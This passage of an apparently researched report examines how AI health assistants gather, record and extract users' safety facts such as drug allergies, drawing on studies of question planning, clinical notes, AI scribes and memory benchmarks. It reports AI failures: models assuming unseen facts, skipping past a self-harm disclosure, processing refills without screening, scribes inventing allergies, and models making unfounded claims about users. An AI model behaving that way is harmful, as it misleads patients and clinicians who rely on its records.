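RAISE treats each set of known attributes as a position in a tree and each further question as a move. It explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. For each sample query it repeats four steps:

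1. Choose the attribute *a* with the highest value of *S*(*a*) + *c* · *p*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).
2. Add that attribute to the known facts, then add others until the budget of questions runs out.
3. Have the model answer the query with those facts, and score the answer for safety.
4. Use the score to update the averages for every attribute on the path.

In the formula, *S*(*a*) is the average safety score after adding *a* to the facts already known. A smaller language model supplies *p*(*a*), an estimate of how much the attribute matters for this query. *N* is the number of visits to all the remaining attributes, *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to this one, and *c* sets the weight of the second term, which shrinks as *n*(*a*) grows. The search therefore favours attributes that have scored well, but it also tries ones that look important and have had few visits.

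The system stores the best sequence for each query. When a user writes, it finds similar stored queries and uses their sequences to guide its questions. After each answer, the model checks whether it has enough information to reply safely, and if not, it moves to the next question.

With RAISE, the average score across the six models rose from 2.86 to 3.77, and the system asked 2.7 questions per user. Without the tree search, a version that only let the model hold back and ask reached 3.56 with 2.5 questions. A company could therefore leave out the search and keep about three quarters of the gain. For one model, Deepseek-7B, planning the sequence with the search raised the score only from 3.06 to 3.07.

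The answers in these tests came from stored profiles, so no user refused, forgot or lied. RAISE also treats every question as the same burden on the user, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. Asking whether someone has harmed themselves is more sensitive than asking their age. The model also decides when it has enough information, and an external safeguard shouldn't rely on that decision, but it can check whether the field its rule needs has an entry.

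### What users would volunteer

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) examines how much safer replies would be if users disclosed information about themselves. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat slightly less suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could do real harm to a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

For each topic, the researchers asked 100 regular users of AI models to rank 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. Health and finance professionals ranked the same facts by their relevance to safe advice. The researchers then added the top one, three or five facts to questions for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

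For the most vulnerable users, a judge model that saw the user's full profile rated the replies 3 out of 7 when the question contained no personal facts and almost 4 when it contained some. Adding facts narrowed the gap between this judge's scores and those of a judge that didn't see the profile, but the second judge still rated the replies about a point higher.

The two rankings were surprisingly similar. On health topics, the users' top five facts and the professionals' top five had 4.5 in common on average. This suggests that people can recognise what matters when they see a list, which is much easier than thinking of it while typing a question. That is a fairly good reason to ask users for these facts.

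The study is limited because it measured what people say they would disclose, not what they actually disclose, and because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge model against human experts. The remaining gap could come from the nine or more facts left out, or from models using the others poorly. PENGUIN gave models the whole profile that the judge saw, which may be one reason its scores rose further. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) builds profiles of real users from their messages, which is more realistic, but those profiles can't include anything a user never typed.

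### What models do when a fact is missing

Chatbots usually answer a health question even when they lack facts that a doctor would often ask for. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians' first replies to written health queries were often a series of questions, while the chatbots gave long lists of possible explanations and occasionally asked a clarifying question.

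Telling a model not to guess has limited benefit. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised caring for a wound while talking to a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 patient questions that needed a reply, 41.9% depended on information that the written procedure couldn't provide, such as what the patient was holding (one asked, "Is this the tape?").

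The researchers put the recorded questions to seven models that could not see the patient. When the models had only the conversation, 68% of replies contained an error on average. That fell to 55% when they also had the full procedure and a clinical handout. However, having the procedure made the models more prone to announce the next step before the patient had finished the current one.

In a further test, the researchers told six models not to infer anything about the patient that the conversation hadn't established. The models still got 47.5% of the questions wrong on average, and even the best combination of model and context got 28.1% wrong. These figures count every type of error, including plain medical mistakes. In the earlier test with the full procedure and handout, about a third of the errors came from treating something unseen as known or moving on too soon. If that share held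 in this test, the models would have made an unsupported assumption in very roughly one reply in six.

The human experts rarely guessed. When they couldn't tell what the patient was holding, they usually described the right object so that the patient could check. They did this for 36 of the 171 recorded questions and asked for clarification in only four. Bali and colleagues conclude that an assistant can answer, describe, ask, or say what it can't know. The choice depends on what the patient can check. A patient can read the label on a packet, but may be unable to tell whether a childhood rash was an allergy.

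Agents that can take actions have a related weakness. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each on 1,200 scenarios, as health assistants that could book appointments and request refills for simulated patients. Pass rates for triage, which includes asking targeted questions before acting, ranged from 32% to 88%. The agents nearly always recognised obvious emergencies but did worse with routine requests. They often processed refills without asking any clinical questions, even for patients on complicated combinations of medicines.

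Triage scores fell most with terse, stoic and sceptical patients. These patients volunteer the least information, so an assistant that relies on the model to ask for it will tend to fail with the users who most need to be asked. The scoring models were about half a point stricter on triage than clinicians, so the true pass rates may be higher.

In the same study, the researchers, who work for Amazon, wrote clinical screening and safety principles into the agent's setup. Its pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure with no change to the model. Vatanparvar and colleagues argue that designers should build screening in rather than leave it to the model's judgement in the moment.

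Asking is also not enough if the model ignores a hesitant answer. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten interviews by a model with six by clinicians. The model identified a safety concern in nine of its interviews and the clinicians in three of theirs, so the model was more reliable at raising the subject. But in six interviews the model changed the topic after a disclosure without acknowledging it. In one, the patient answered a question about self-harm with "not really" and added that they sometimes got tired of everything. The model moved on to their concentration. A clinician who met a similar deflection stayed with the subject for six turns and asked about means. The samples are small, but an extractor might easily turn "not really" into "no".

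A larger catalogue of mistakes shows where asking the user better questions would not help. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, used models to find 7,010 mistakes in simulated consultations. When the researchers turned each mistake into a single question, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390 of them. They repeated 74.1% of the mistakes in patient safety and triage but 2.9% of those in lifestyle advice. Medical experts confirmed 211 distinct mistakes, and twelve models then answered between 13% and 53% of the resulting questions correctly. The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so these figures do not measure everyday failure rates.

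In one of the consultations, the patient says they take ibuprofen. The model playing the doctor proposes an antidepressant and reports no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. An external rule could catch that error. Asking another question would not help, because the patient had already mentioned the ibuprofen.

### When to ask

An assistant can ask for safety facts when someone signs up, when a relevant topic comes up, or when it is about to send a risky reply. None of these studies compared the three directly, so the comparison below relies partly on judgement.

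| | Intake form | Question triggered by the topic | Question before a risky reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Every new user fills in allergies, medicines and conditions | The user mentions an infection, and the allergy field says "not asked" | The draft reply names amoxicillin, and the allergy field says "not asked" |
| Burden | Highest, and it falls on everyone | A question or two for some users | One question for few users, but it delays the answer they want |
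| Privacy | The company holds facts that it may never need | It holds facts related to topics the user raised | It holds the least |
| Facts gained | The most, including facts the user would never think to mention | Those linked to the topic | Only those the rule needs |
| Main weakness | Hurried answers, which then go out of date | The rule may not recognise the topic | The rule may not recognise the risk |

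Only 3% of the patients in Stuttgart said that their interview took too long, but they were in hospital, and most of them thought that it would help their treatment. Someone who has just installed a meal-planning app has less reason to put up with a long form. People interviewed for *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish study, said that patients don't always know what information a clinician needs. Most questions on an intake form seem irrelevant to the person filling it in, and one clinician in the study said that some patients don't answer such questions properly.

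Asking before a risky reply is probably the best default for a general assistant, because the user can see why the question matters and the company collects little that it doesn't use. A service devoted to medicines has good reason to add a short form, since its rules will repeatedly need the same few facts. Forms are a poor way to ask about self-harm. The 2019 survey suggests that many people would leave the question blank, and a conversation at least allows a second, gentler question.

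### One question, worked through

Suppose the extractor dropped the remark about the closing throat, so the allergy field is marked "not asked". The user now asks which antibiotics treat a tooth infection, and the model drafts a reply that names amoxicillin. The rule matches amoxicillin to the penicillins and, because the field is marked "not asked", holds the draft while the assistant asks the user about reactions to them.

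"Do you have any allergies?" is too vague. The user may think of pollen, or may regard the throat episode as a side effect. "Are you allergic to penicillin?" works only if they know that amoxicillin is a penicillin. A better version names the drugs and the symptoms, and gives the reason:

> Has an antibiotic such as amoxicillin or penicillin ever given you a rash, swelling, a tight throat or trouble breathing? A common treatment for tooth infections can be dangerous for people who have had a reaction like that.

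A model can adapt this wording to the conversation, but it shouldn't change the content. *Project Hermes* (2026) describes a way to prevent that in a system that asks people about possible symptoms after a signal from a wearable device. Each question is a template based on clinical knowledge, and the model only rephrases it. Software then checks that the new version still contains the key symptom terms, and sends the original template if it doesn't. In the amoxicillin case, the required terms would include the drug names and all four symptoms.

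The designer also has to decide in advance what each kind of answer puts in the record.

| The user's answer | Entry in the state record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Amoxicillin made my throat close" | Amoxicillin, throat closed, with the user's words and the date | Ask when it happened and what treatment they had |
| "No, never" | No known reaction to antibiotics, with the date and a link to the message | Let the rule check the draft again |
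| "Maybe a rash when I was little" | Possible reaction, drug unknown | Ask whether they or a relative remember the drug |
| "No idea" | Asked, user doesn't know | Apply the policy for missing facts |
| The user ignores the question and repeats their own | Asked, no answer | Explain the reason once more, then apply the same policy |

The second entry is narrower than "no known allergies" because the user has said nothing about latex or aspirin. The third needs a follow-up for the same reason that "not really" did in the psychiatric interview. If the user mentions a swollen face or difficulty breathing, the AI should advise urgent care immediately, without waiting for these answers.

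Some users will wrongly say "no", as the patients with diabetes did. The assistant can give those who answered too quickly another chance to remember by describing what to check, as the experts tend to do. If the assistant goes ahead, it can mention that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that anyone who has reacted to a penicillin should tell the dentist before taking it.

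## How much of a consultation reaches the medical record

Even if the user clearly answers the assistant's question about penicillin, a person or a program still has to write the answer down. Researchers have measured this step in hospitals and clinics, where a clinician or an AI system listens to a patient and then writes a note. Much of what patients say is left out of the note, and some notes contain things nobody said.

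### Comparing the note with a recording

Omissions can't be identified from the note alone, so researchers record and transcribe the consultation, list the points that came up, and look for each one in the note. They can also check each statement in the note against the transcript to find those that have no source in the conversation.

Many tests of AI note-writers score the software's notes against the doctor's own note instead of the transcript. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways this is unfair. The software loses marks for recording something true that the doctor left out, and for "omitting" something the doctor wrote down but never said aloud, which no system working from the audio could have known.

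Recordings can also miss parts of a consultation. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that compared what clinicians did with indirect evidence such as records. In one of them, video captured a median of 48% of the consultation's content. A point missing from the visit's note may also be elsewhere in the chart, since a doctor who can see an allergy on the allergy list has little reason to write it again. Comparing a recording with the note also can't show whether an omission harmed anyone.

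The same review suggests that conversation is less likely to be recorded than measurements. In one British study of 516 consultations, the records included 83% of the blood pressure checks, but only 31% of the advice about smoking and 29% of the advice about alcohol. The review's literature search ended in 2004, and these figures cover what doctors did rather than what patients said. Still, a drug reaction that a patient mentions is more like advice than like a blood pressure reading, because it produces no number or order form.

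### Ward rounds on camera

On a surgical ward round, a senior doctor usually does most of the talking and the most junior one writes the note. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 ward-round encounters with 78 patients at two Australian hospitals. They split each transcript into discussion points. A senior clinician from outside the study graded the points by importance, and other clinicians reviewed the grades. A point was "major" if leaving it out of the notes was likely to directly or seriously affect the patient's progress, or to delay their discharge. Two investigators then compared the points with the notes.

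| Importance | Points | Recorded correctly | Recorded incorrectly | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1,230 | 67.6% | 4.1% | 28.3% |
| Minor | 545 | 55.0% | 4.4% | 40.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of major points omitted as 32.4%, but that figure includes the 4.1% that the interns recorded incorrectly.

Some of the incorrect entries reversed what people had said. One patient told the team, "I still feel nauseous… it's very uncomfortable", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting" and "Feeling well in herself". In another case, the team decided to take out a urinary drain, but according to the note, the catheter and drain should stay in. A drain output of 20 mL was recorded as 280 mL.

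Accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% across interns. The extremes may rest on little data, because a quarter of the interns documented three rounds or fewer. Still, which intern wrote the note was the strongest predictor of accuracy, while the intern's experience made no measurable difference. A hospital that measured only its average accuracy would miss such differences, and so would a company that tested one extractor and then switched to another.

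Everyone knew the consultations were being filmed, which probably made the notes better than usual. Treloar and colleagues did not follow the patients to see whether any omission affected their care. They also did not report allergies separately, and many of the major points, such as a booking for surgery, are not the kind of safety information a safeguard needs.

### Statements with no source

Three American studies examined the opposite error more closely. For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues had actors pose as ordinary patients and secretly record their visits to 36 physicians. This removes the main weakness of the ward-round study, because doctors who believe the patient is real have no reason to write more careful notes than usual. The 105 notes contained 636 errors. Physicians left out a finding in 455 cases and recorded one that never took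 place in 181. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error.

Some of these additions affect payment. The recordings supported the fourth billing level for 23 visits, but the notes supported it for 40. A company that builds a chat assistant doesn't bill by the length of its records, so this pressure to add material should be absent.

Prefilled text is a more worrying cause, because software can easily reproduce it. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 encounters. The trainees believed the study was about how they spent their time. Observers noted each physical examination, and audio recordings showed which symptoms were discussed.

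Doctors typically documented reviewing symptoms in 14 body systems, but the recordings typically confirmed five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. In more than half of the encounters, the doctor had used a blanket statement that all other systems were negative. When the researchers ignored that statement, the confirmed share rose only to 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

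These figures may overstate the danger, because the doctors mostly did examine the part of the body that the patient had come about. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Focusing on the complaint is sensible medicine, but it makes the record less reliable for a later safeguard, which often needs a fact unrelated to the conversation in which it was recorded. Entries of "normal" or "none" are least trustworthy for such facts. The Swabi nurses' "no known drug allergy" entries deserve the same doubt.

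For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues recorded 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. They separated issues the patient raised from issues the clinician raised.

| Notes that covered the issues raised in the visit | Raised by the patient | Raised by the clinician |
|---|---|---|
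| Biomedical | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 49 (49%) |
| Psychosocial | 22 of 49 (45%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |

A note counted as incomplete if it left out even one issue, so the 69% in the table is not the share of patients' medical concerns that went unrecorded. The difference between the columns is more useful, because it shows that clinicians tended to write down what they had asked about and left out more of what patients brought up themselves. The remark about amoxicillin in a chat about travel was also volunteered, so it belongs in the left-hand column.

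Nearly half of the notes also referred to information that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues suspect that this information came from templates, which can insert standard examination findings or old lists of medicines and allergies into a new note.

### Omission, contradiction and invention

These errors have various names in the studies, but there are three kinds: leaving out something the patient said, recording the opposite, and recording something nobody said. Each kind causes a different problem for the amoxicillin rule.

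| Error | What the user said | What the record holds | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Amoxicillin closed their throat | Nothing | It can trigger a question, if the designer has provided one |
| Contradiction | Amoxicillin closed their throat | "No known drug allergies" | It lets amoxicillin through |
| Invention of a danger | Nothing about allergies | Penicillin allergy | It blocks a suitable antibiotic |
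| Invention of a reassurance | Nothing about allergies | "No known drug allergies" | It lets amoxicillin through |

On the ward rounds, omissions of major points outnumbered contradictions by about seven to one. Omissions are the main danger to a safeguard that treats an empty field as "no allergy". A safeguard that prompts for the missing information whenever the field is empty can recover many omitted facts, but an entry of "none" won't trigger the prompt, even if it is wrong. As designers handle empty fields better, contradictions and invented reassurances make up more of the remaining risk, even though they are rare to begin with.

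### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which a clinician is then supposed to check. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight simulated consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the summaries with human-checked transcripts. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

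| Error | Share of all errors | Share of that kind rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy, which contradicts the audio | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination, which has no basis in the audio | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An omission was much less likely to be serious than a hallucination, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors. The percentages are consistent with about 204 errors in the 56 summaries, which would mean 9 serious omissions, 3 serious inaccuracies and 3 serious hallucinations. The finding about hallucinations is therefore based on only a few cases. It is still plausible, because one hallucination added a medicine that nobody had mentioned and another described a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

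Every product made errors, and the median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that none of six AI scribes was consistently free of errors.

Those products are now one or two years old. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which gave 565 notes (*One note in three*, 2026). AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important. Only 618 remained. By this strict count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

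The largest group of errors, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medicines. Removing repeats left about 47 distinct errors. In one consultation the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the scribe entered an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so the invented allergy could have led someone to withhold it. A third note listed a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned in place of the ibuprofen the patient took for cramps.

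Fox and colleagues also measured how far the result depends on the reviewer by giving one model the same 1,295 possible errors twice. When told to refute any error it defensibly could, the model upheld 9.3% of them, and 27.8% of the notes counted as containing an error. When told to judge as someone would before signing the note, it upheld 79.0%, and 96.5% of the notes counted as containing an error. An AI scribe's error rate therefore means very little without the standard used to judge the errors.

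Two clinicians checked small samples. One upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and the other upheld all 12. They also saw 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags, and these samples don't show which.

The difference in standards probably also explains why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors here and 83.8% in the study by Draper and colleagues. A strict reviewer can easily dismiss a missing detail as unimportant, but not a wrong dose.

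### Scribes in working clinics

Evaluations in real clinics cover more notes but examine them less closely. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of 356 of these notes. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had garbled or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the rated notes, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

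The serious errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and a note that left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. One scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's own, which the physician rated as fairly minor. In a state record, the same mistake would distort every later check for drug interactions.

The 18% figure is probably too low. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they judged the notes from memory, usually within a few hours and without a recording. A physician who has forgotten a passing remark can't notice that it is missing. Their usual editing is only a limited check, because 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data went into the record unchanged.

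It is unclear whether AI scribes write better or worse notes than people. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) reports an outpatient trial with only 18 pairs of notes, in which AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* (2026) reports a larger test on five standardised cases, in which 18 human note-takers outscored 11 AI tools. These are mostly ratings of overall quality, and a pleasant, well-organised note can still omit important information such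 as an allergy.

### How far the rates apply to a chat assistant

Typed text avoids the mishearing that can occur when software transcribes speech. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language scribe that transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

Most of the omissions would remain even if the model misheard nothing. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave the model professional transcripts of 14 simulated visits. Fox and colleagues report that omissions still made up 86.3% of its errors. In their own study, one of the three scribes also worked from text, and 21.3% of its notes contained an error, compared with about 40% for the two that worked from audio. Working from text may explain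 part of that gap, but the products also differed in other ways.

A stronger reason to expect better results from an assistant is that a state record consists of fields, whereas a clinical note is a narrative that has to be short. In the 45 rehabilitation sessions that Hossain and colleagues studied, the therapist's note had about one word for every thirteen in the transcript, so writing it mostly meant leaving things out. An allergy field has no such limit, and it specifies what the extractor should look for.

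In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists wear camera glasses while acting out 100 medication histories. A Gemini model filled in set fields for allergies, medicines, doses and other details. It got 98% of 2,160 entries right from video and 81% from audio alone. Most of the difference came from details on the packet that nobody read out, such as the tablet's strength.

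With video, the model got the allergy field wrong in at most two of the 100 interviews. In one of those, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A safeguard can't detect this kind of error, where the record contradicts the facts. The interviews were short, tidy and designed to cover these fields, so the result is close to a best case. The result is a fair guide to what happens after an assistant asks a direct question and gets a direct answer.

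The clinic studies are the better guide to remarks that users make in passing, though they don't give a rate. They count every detail, from drain outputs to sick notes, and safety facts may be recorded more reliably than most. On the ward rounds, interns omitted major points less often than minor ones, but only by about 12 percentage points. The Veterans Affairs notes left out more of what patients raised unprompted, and in the newest scribe study, allergies and medicines were the largest group of errors. None of this suggests that an extractor will recognise a safety fact just because it is important.

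Scribes also make mistakes with corrections, and typed text won't prevent this problem. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as if the patient had received it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how scribes work, lists this among their predictable faults. A user might write that they are allergic to penicillin and then, two messages later, that they have checked and it was a sulfa drug. An extractor that keeps the earlier statement would record an allergy the user doesn't have and miss the one they do.

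Unlike the ward-round interns, an assistant can keep the whole transcript and compare the record with it before anyone relies on the record. Hossain and colleagues automated this comparison for AI scribes. A model lists the medical concepts in the transcript, software checks which of them are missing from the draft note, and a model adds each missing one with the lines that support it. This improved recall in every condition they tested, but by 7.08 percentage points at most. The method also depends on the first list. If the model that reads the transcript doesn't list a closing throat as a medical concept, the software can't detect that the note omits it.

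## Extracting facts from a conversation automatically

Chat assistants that remember their users generally use a language model to extract facts from conversations. After an exchange, software sends the latest messages to the model, which returns a list of facts, and ordinary code selects which ones to save. No clinician signs the result, so a mistake stays in the record unless a later step corrects it.

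### From a sentence to an entry

*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which a small model, such as GPT-4.1-mini, is prompted to act only as a fact extractor. The model returns at most ten facts per turn in JSON, a text format built from named fields. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value ("user", "lives in", "Toronto"), along with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

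A state record needs more specific fields, which the prompt can list. Suppose the user writes, "Amoxicillin once made my throat close, so I'm nervous about getting ill out there." The prompt asks for any bad reaction to a drug, who had it, and the words that report it. A good extractor would return this candidate:

```
{"person": "user", "drug": "amoxicillin", "reaction": "throat closed",
 "confidence": 0.95, "source": "Amoxicillin once made my throat close"}
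```

Software then checks that every required field is present and that the drug has a code in the vocabulary. The database engine described in *post-graph-rag* (2026), which stores facts drawn from text, drops any record that fails such checks without trying to repair it. That keeps malformed entries out, but a dropped allergy leaves the same blank as one the user never mentioned, so the software should at least log the failure and try again.

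NeuSymMS then merges the extracted facts using rules written in CLIPS, an expert-system tool from NASA. The rules skip exact duplicates and treat two values as the same if their spelling is at least 85% similar. This is sensible for employers' names but risky for drugs. It would probably merge hydroxyprogesterone with medroxyprogesterone, which are different hormones. For a relation that can hold only one value, such as a home town, a new value replaces the old one. Allergies have to allow several values, or recording a peanut allergy would erase the amoxicillin entry.

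The last step is to commit the entry. NeuSymMS discards candidates with a confidence below 0.3 and sorts the rest into nine categories, none of which is health. It saves personal facts and preferences for the long term. By default, a fact that matches no category becomes "other", and the system deactivates it after 24 hours if nothing has used it. An allergy could easily end up in "other" unless somebody wrote a rule for it. A denial such as "I'm not allergic to penicillin" can remove an earlier entry, but the system doesn't store the denial itself, so the record can't show that the user answered the question.

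The table compares the good result with two bad ones. In the last column, the user was talking about their sister.

| | Good extraction | Omission | Wrong attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Amoxicillin once made my throat close" | "Amoxicillin once made my throat close" | "Amoxicillin once made my sister's throat close" |
| Person | User | No entry | User |
| Drug | Amoxicillin, coded as a penicillin | No entry | Amoxicillin, coded as a penicillin |
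| Reaction | Throat closed | No entry | Throat closed |
| Effect when the user asks about a tooth infection | The rule blocks amoxicillin | The rule finds nothing to match | The rule blocks amoxicillin without need |

All three results pass the format check, because an empty list and an entry about the wrong person are both valid JSON. The opposite mistake, recording the user's own reaction as their sister's, would be worse because it would leave the user with no protection.

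Errors in single fields also add up. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of an extractor that gets each field right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, a record with 20 fields is entirely correct only 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. For the seven-field allergy entry described earlier, the figure would be about 81%. The harm depends on which field is wrong, since an error in the date of the reaction matters little but one in the drug or the person can stop the rule from working.

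### How much extractors miss

Most tests of AI memory score an assistant's answers to questions, which doesn't show whether a missing fact was never saved or was saved but not retrieved. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, scores extraction separately. Its data contain 30,073 rounds of generated conversation between an assistant and 20 fictional users whose careers, health, relationships and tastes change over the years, along with 14,948 labelled facts. Human annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

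After each session, the benchmark retrieves what the memory system saved, and GPT-4o compares it with the labelled facts. The two main scores are:

- Recall = *N*<sub>correct</sub> / *N*<sub>should</sub>, the number of facts extracted correctly divided by the number that the system should have extracted.
- Accuracy = Σ*s*<sub>*j*</sub> / *N*<sub>extract</sub>, where *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the score for saved entry *j* and *N*<sub>extract</sub> is the number of entries saved.

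A third score measures the share of distractors that the system leaves out of memory, so higher is better. Distractors are false statements the assistant makes about the user that the user doesn't confirm.

Chen and colleagues tested Mem0 in its standard and graph versions, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep, as they stood in late 2025. Zep offered no way to retrieve everything it had saved from a session, so it has no extraction score. Two later papers report much higher recall on the same data. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, trained two small extraction models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, tested MOSAIC, a system that runs on Qwen3.5-plus.

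| System, on the medium-length set | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% |
| MOSAIC (July 2026) | 83.9% | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| MemReader, 0.6 billion (April 2026) | 88.4% | 95.7% | 33.8% |
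| MemReader, 4 billion (April 2026) | 96.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% |

MemTensor, the company behind HaluMem, also makes MemOS and MemReader, so the products with the best recall in both rounds are its own. The later papers copied the older scores from HaluMem without rerunning those systems, and MemReader's results come from a different judge model, GPT-4.1-mini. A change of judge can't easily explain the jump from about 43% to over 80%, but the smaller gaps in the table may not reflect real differences between the systems.

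Irrelevant conversation made some systems much worse at extracting facts. The long version of the benchmark keeps the same facts but adds questions about history, science and mathematics. Mem0's recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, while MemOS's rose to 81.9%. A remark about amoxicillin in a chat about flights and hotels is also surrounded by unrelated talk, so a company can't assume that an extractor that works on short, personal conversations will find it.

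Chen and colleagues suggest that extractors tend to miss less important facts, because recall was higher when they weighted facts by importance (65.0% for Mem0 and 84.8% for MemOS). However, the weighted score also gives half marks for partly extracted facts, which raises it regardless of the facts' importance.

HaluMem groups its facts into personal traits, events and relationships, so it doesn't report a rate for allergies. The systems it tested also had to determine which facts were worth keeping. An extractor with an allergy field is set up to look for allergies and should do better, as the Gemini model did with the acted medication histories.

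How a remark is worded also affects whether a model extracts the facts in it. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) measured how often a model found medical decisions in clinical text. It found 58% of those in telegraphic phrases and 24% of those in the most narrative ones. Recall was 37% for passages with hedges and 48% for those without. For passages with a negation it was 40%, compared with 49% for those without one. These figures count only close matches to the exact wording, and overall recall rose from 48% to 71% under a looser standard. The differences are still a problem for a safeguard, because users tell stories, hedge ("I think it was amoxicillin") and answer in negatives.

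### Facts that nobody stated

Extractors also save things that the user never said. In one HaluMem example, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends are Linda and Mark. The user mentions Linda and Joseph in reply, but the system still saves Mark. An extractor could similarly record that a user has no drug allergies because the assistant said "since you have no drug allergies" and the user didn't correct it. An extractor for safety facts should accept only the user's messages as evidence, though it may need the assistant's question to interpret a "yes".

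A model can also fill gaps with guesses. In August 2026, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested what they call over-inference, meaning claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about each of 150 fictional people. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups:

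| Basis of the claim | Average share |
|---|---|
| Restates what the user said | 25.9% |
| Follows by one step of common sense | 32.5% |
| Relies on a stereotype | 10.5% |
| Has no basis | 31.1% |

The last two groups count as over-inference and make up 41.6% of the claims, ranging from 35.1% to 48.7% across models. Sun and colleagues conclude that nearly half of what a personalised model "knows" about a user was never communicated. About three quarters was never explicitly stated, but some of that can fairly be inferred from what was. A human annotator and the judge model agreed on whether a claim was over-inference for 95% of 400 claims.

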